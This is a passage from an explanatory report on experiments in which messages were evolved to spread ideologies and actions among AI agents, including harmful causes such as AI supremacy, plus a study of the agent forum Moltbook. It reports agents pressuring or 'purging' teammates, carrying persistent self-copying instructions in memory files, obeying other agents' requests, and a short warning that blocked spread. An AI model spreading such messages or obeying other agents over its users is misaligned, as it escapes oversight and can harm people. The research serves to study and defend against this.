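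Agents reasoned more in the AI welfare runs. They asked each other what the strongest argument is that biological minds are special, and why it fails. One GPT-5.4 agent said that a mind's moral standing depends on its capacities and interests, not on what it is made of, a position many philosophers would take seriously. But we can't tell whether the reasoning helped the idea spread, because nobody tried the same cause with a worse argument.

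Agents that adopted the harmful causes often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, which is pressure rather than argument. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

The researchers did test one feature that has nothing to do with a cause's merits. Whatever the cause, successful messages tended to share a peculiar style, with talk of resonance, echoes, consciousness and science-fiction "nodes". This style came mainly from the model that wrote the messages, since most of it was already there in messages that had never gone through selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence, for example, appeared in 96% of those messages and 99% of selected ones. Some of the accuracy in the arithmetic market may likewise have come from the model that rewrote the instructions.

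Even so, the style seems to have helped somewhat. When the researchers had a model rewrite the messages without it, keeping the content as close as possible, most messages for harmful causes spread less well. The drop was smaller for the welfare causes. The results were noisy, and one message for American dominance spread better after the rewrite.

### Steady recruitment for a fading cause

In the second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards kept no memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. An agent that adopted an idea had to write it down, find it again when it next started and explain it to a stranger. The researchers followed these chains for up to ten steps. They recorded whether each agent's files would lead it to pass something on, and separately questioned it to see whether it still held the original ideology.

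In some chains, recruitment held steady while the original ideology faded, so the agents ended up recruiting each other to a different cause. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a practice of treating the next mind as real and asking it to do the same. A message about American dominance turned into the observation that agents depend on the computer systems they run on.

Each agent explained the idea in its own words, and the content drifted towards what agents found acceptable, as we would expect from Sperber's theory of attraction. The idea also blended with the agents' standard instructions to be helpful. One message about AI supremacy ended up as a plan to keep things in order until people decided what the agents should do.

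Other chains kept their ideology mostly intact for ten steps. Selection had favoured messages containing a request to be copied word for word, like Blackmore's "Copy me!". Agents of the same kind both copied and rebuilt ideas, so these experiments don't settle which of the two processes spreads ideas.

Rebuilding a moral argument could harm it, and so could copying it exactly. People who read only part of the solution to the marriage puzzle often restored the missing steps, but in the fading chains, rebuilding gradually removed the moral claim and left the recruiting. Exact copying would preserve the claim along with any flaw in the argument for it.

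The researchers also made messages that asked agents to carry out a particular action rather than adopt a cause. The actions ranged from mildly annoying to destructive. Over 20 steps, some of these messages changed in ways that made them spread better. In one successful version, an agent had added that each newcomer should understand why it was choosing to continue, and that this wasn't blind obedience. There was no good reason to carry out any of the actions, so talking about having reasons can apparently help an idea spread even when there are none.

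An idea's reach also depends on how many others an agent meets. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability *p*, the number of carriers grows only if the average carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents who don't yet have the idea. For the action messages, *p* was 55% when agents had saved the message where they would see it every time they woke up, and 17% when they had saved it elsewhere. The average carrier would therefore have to meet about two such agents in the first case, and about six in the second, for the message to spread.

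### A warning about form

A short warning stopped the action messages almost completely. It told agents that self-spreading ideas were going around, and that they should refuse any request to do something and pass it on. The researchers then ran 15 generations of selection, with more than 150 messages, to try to get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but no message got further than one step. In many of the original tests, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to drop the idea.

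They didn't test the warning on the moral causes, so we don't know whether it would work as well there. It also has a drawback, because it tells agents to judge a message by its form rather than its merits. The abolitionists asked their readers to spread the word, and an agent with this warning might have rejected their appeals along with the chain letters. This drawback may be minor, since an agent that accepts a good argument can decide for itself whether to mention it to others.

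Having work to do also gave agents some protection, because they often got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. So did thinking they were on a social network, which made them more suspicious of strangers. A model's general ability was a poor guide to how easily it could be infected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even harmless messages of this type because it treated self-copying itself as a bad sign, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5.

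### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents could post, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. The forum looked like a chance to see which moral and religious ideas spread when no people are involved.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of over two million registered agents with no human users involved. This is hard to accept, given the evidence of human involvement. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

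Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas people give instructions at irregular times. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 0.5, 1, 20 and 2.5 hours give about 1.4. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

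A security breach allowed a test of the method. The site went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first, and 88% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. That supports the method, but the percentages are rough, because an agent can post irregularly without human direction and can post at regular intervals while following a person's instructions. Promotional language, which might also indicate human involvement, was about equally common among regular and irregular agents.

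Li also traced six ideas or events that had gone viral, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Agents may still have spread what people started, but they rarely conversed, since about 94% of comments replied directly to a post and not to another comment. Li estimates that the features of a post's content fade with a half-life of 0.72 replies in threads that autonomous agents started, and 0.58 in threads that people started. If the fading is exponential, only about 6% and 3% remain after three replies, respectively. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly suggests that the site may have been a thin imitation of human online behaviour, without sustained exchange.

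Anger didn't spread far either. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and found that negative posts drew many more replies than others. But the replies were mostly neutral, and negativity showed little sign of carrying over from one day to the next.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for mind viruses. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts up to mid-March. Around 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, tried to get agents to spread a message. For each of several messages that at first seemed to have caught on, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent was an appeal to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts posting in step produced most of the traffic, and the forum soon went quiet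 when they stopped. A few other agents had obeyed the appeal, but nobody seems to have picked it up from them. Post counts alone would have shown a rise that might have been mistaken for contagion.

Crustafarianism was a partial exception. More agents posted about it on their own, and some continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But it was famous among people, so some owners may have told their agents to join.

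The researchers then built a small imitation of Moltbook and used selection to look for posts that would spread there. Some posts persuaded the first agent that read them. That agent then wrote about the idea in its own words, mixed with the philosophical talk that filled the site, and its post never persuaded a second agent. Even a harmless message about welcoming newcomers failed in this way. The only partial success came from a program that rewrote an agent's files directly instead of persuading it.

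Agents on such a site skim crowded feeds, distrust strangers and seldom reply to a reply. A good moral argument would have died out there just as fast, so the fact that bad ones died out doesn't show that the agents can recognize bad arguments.
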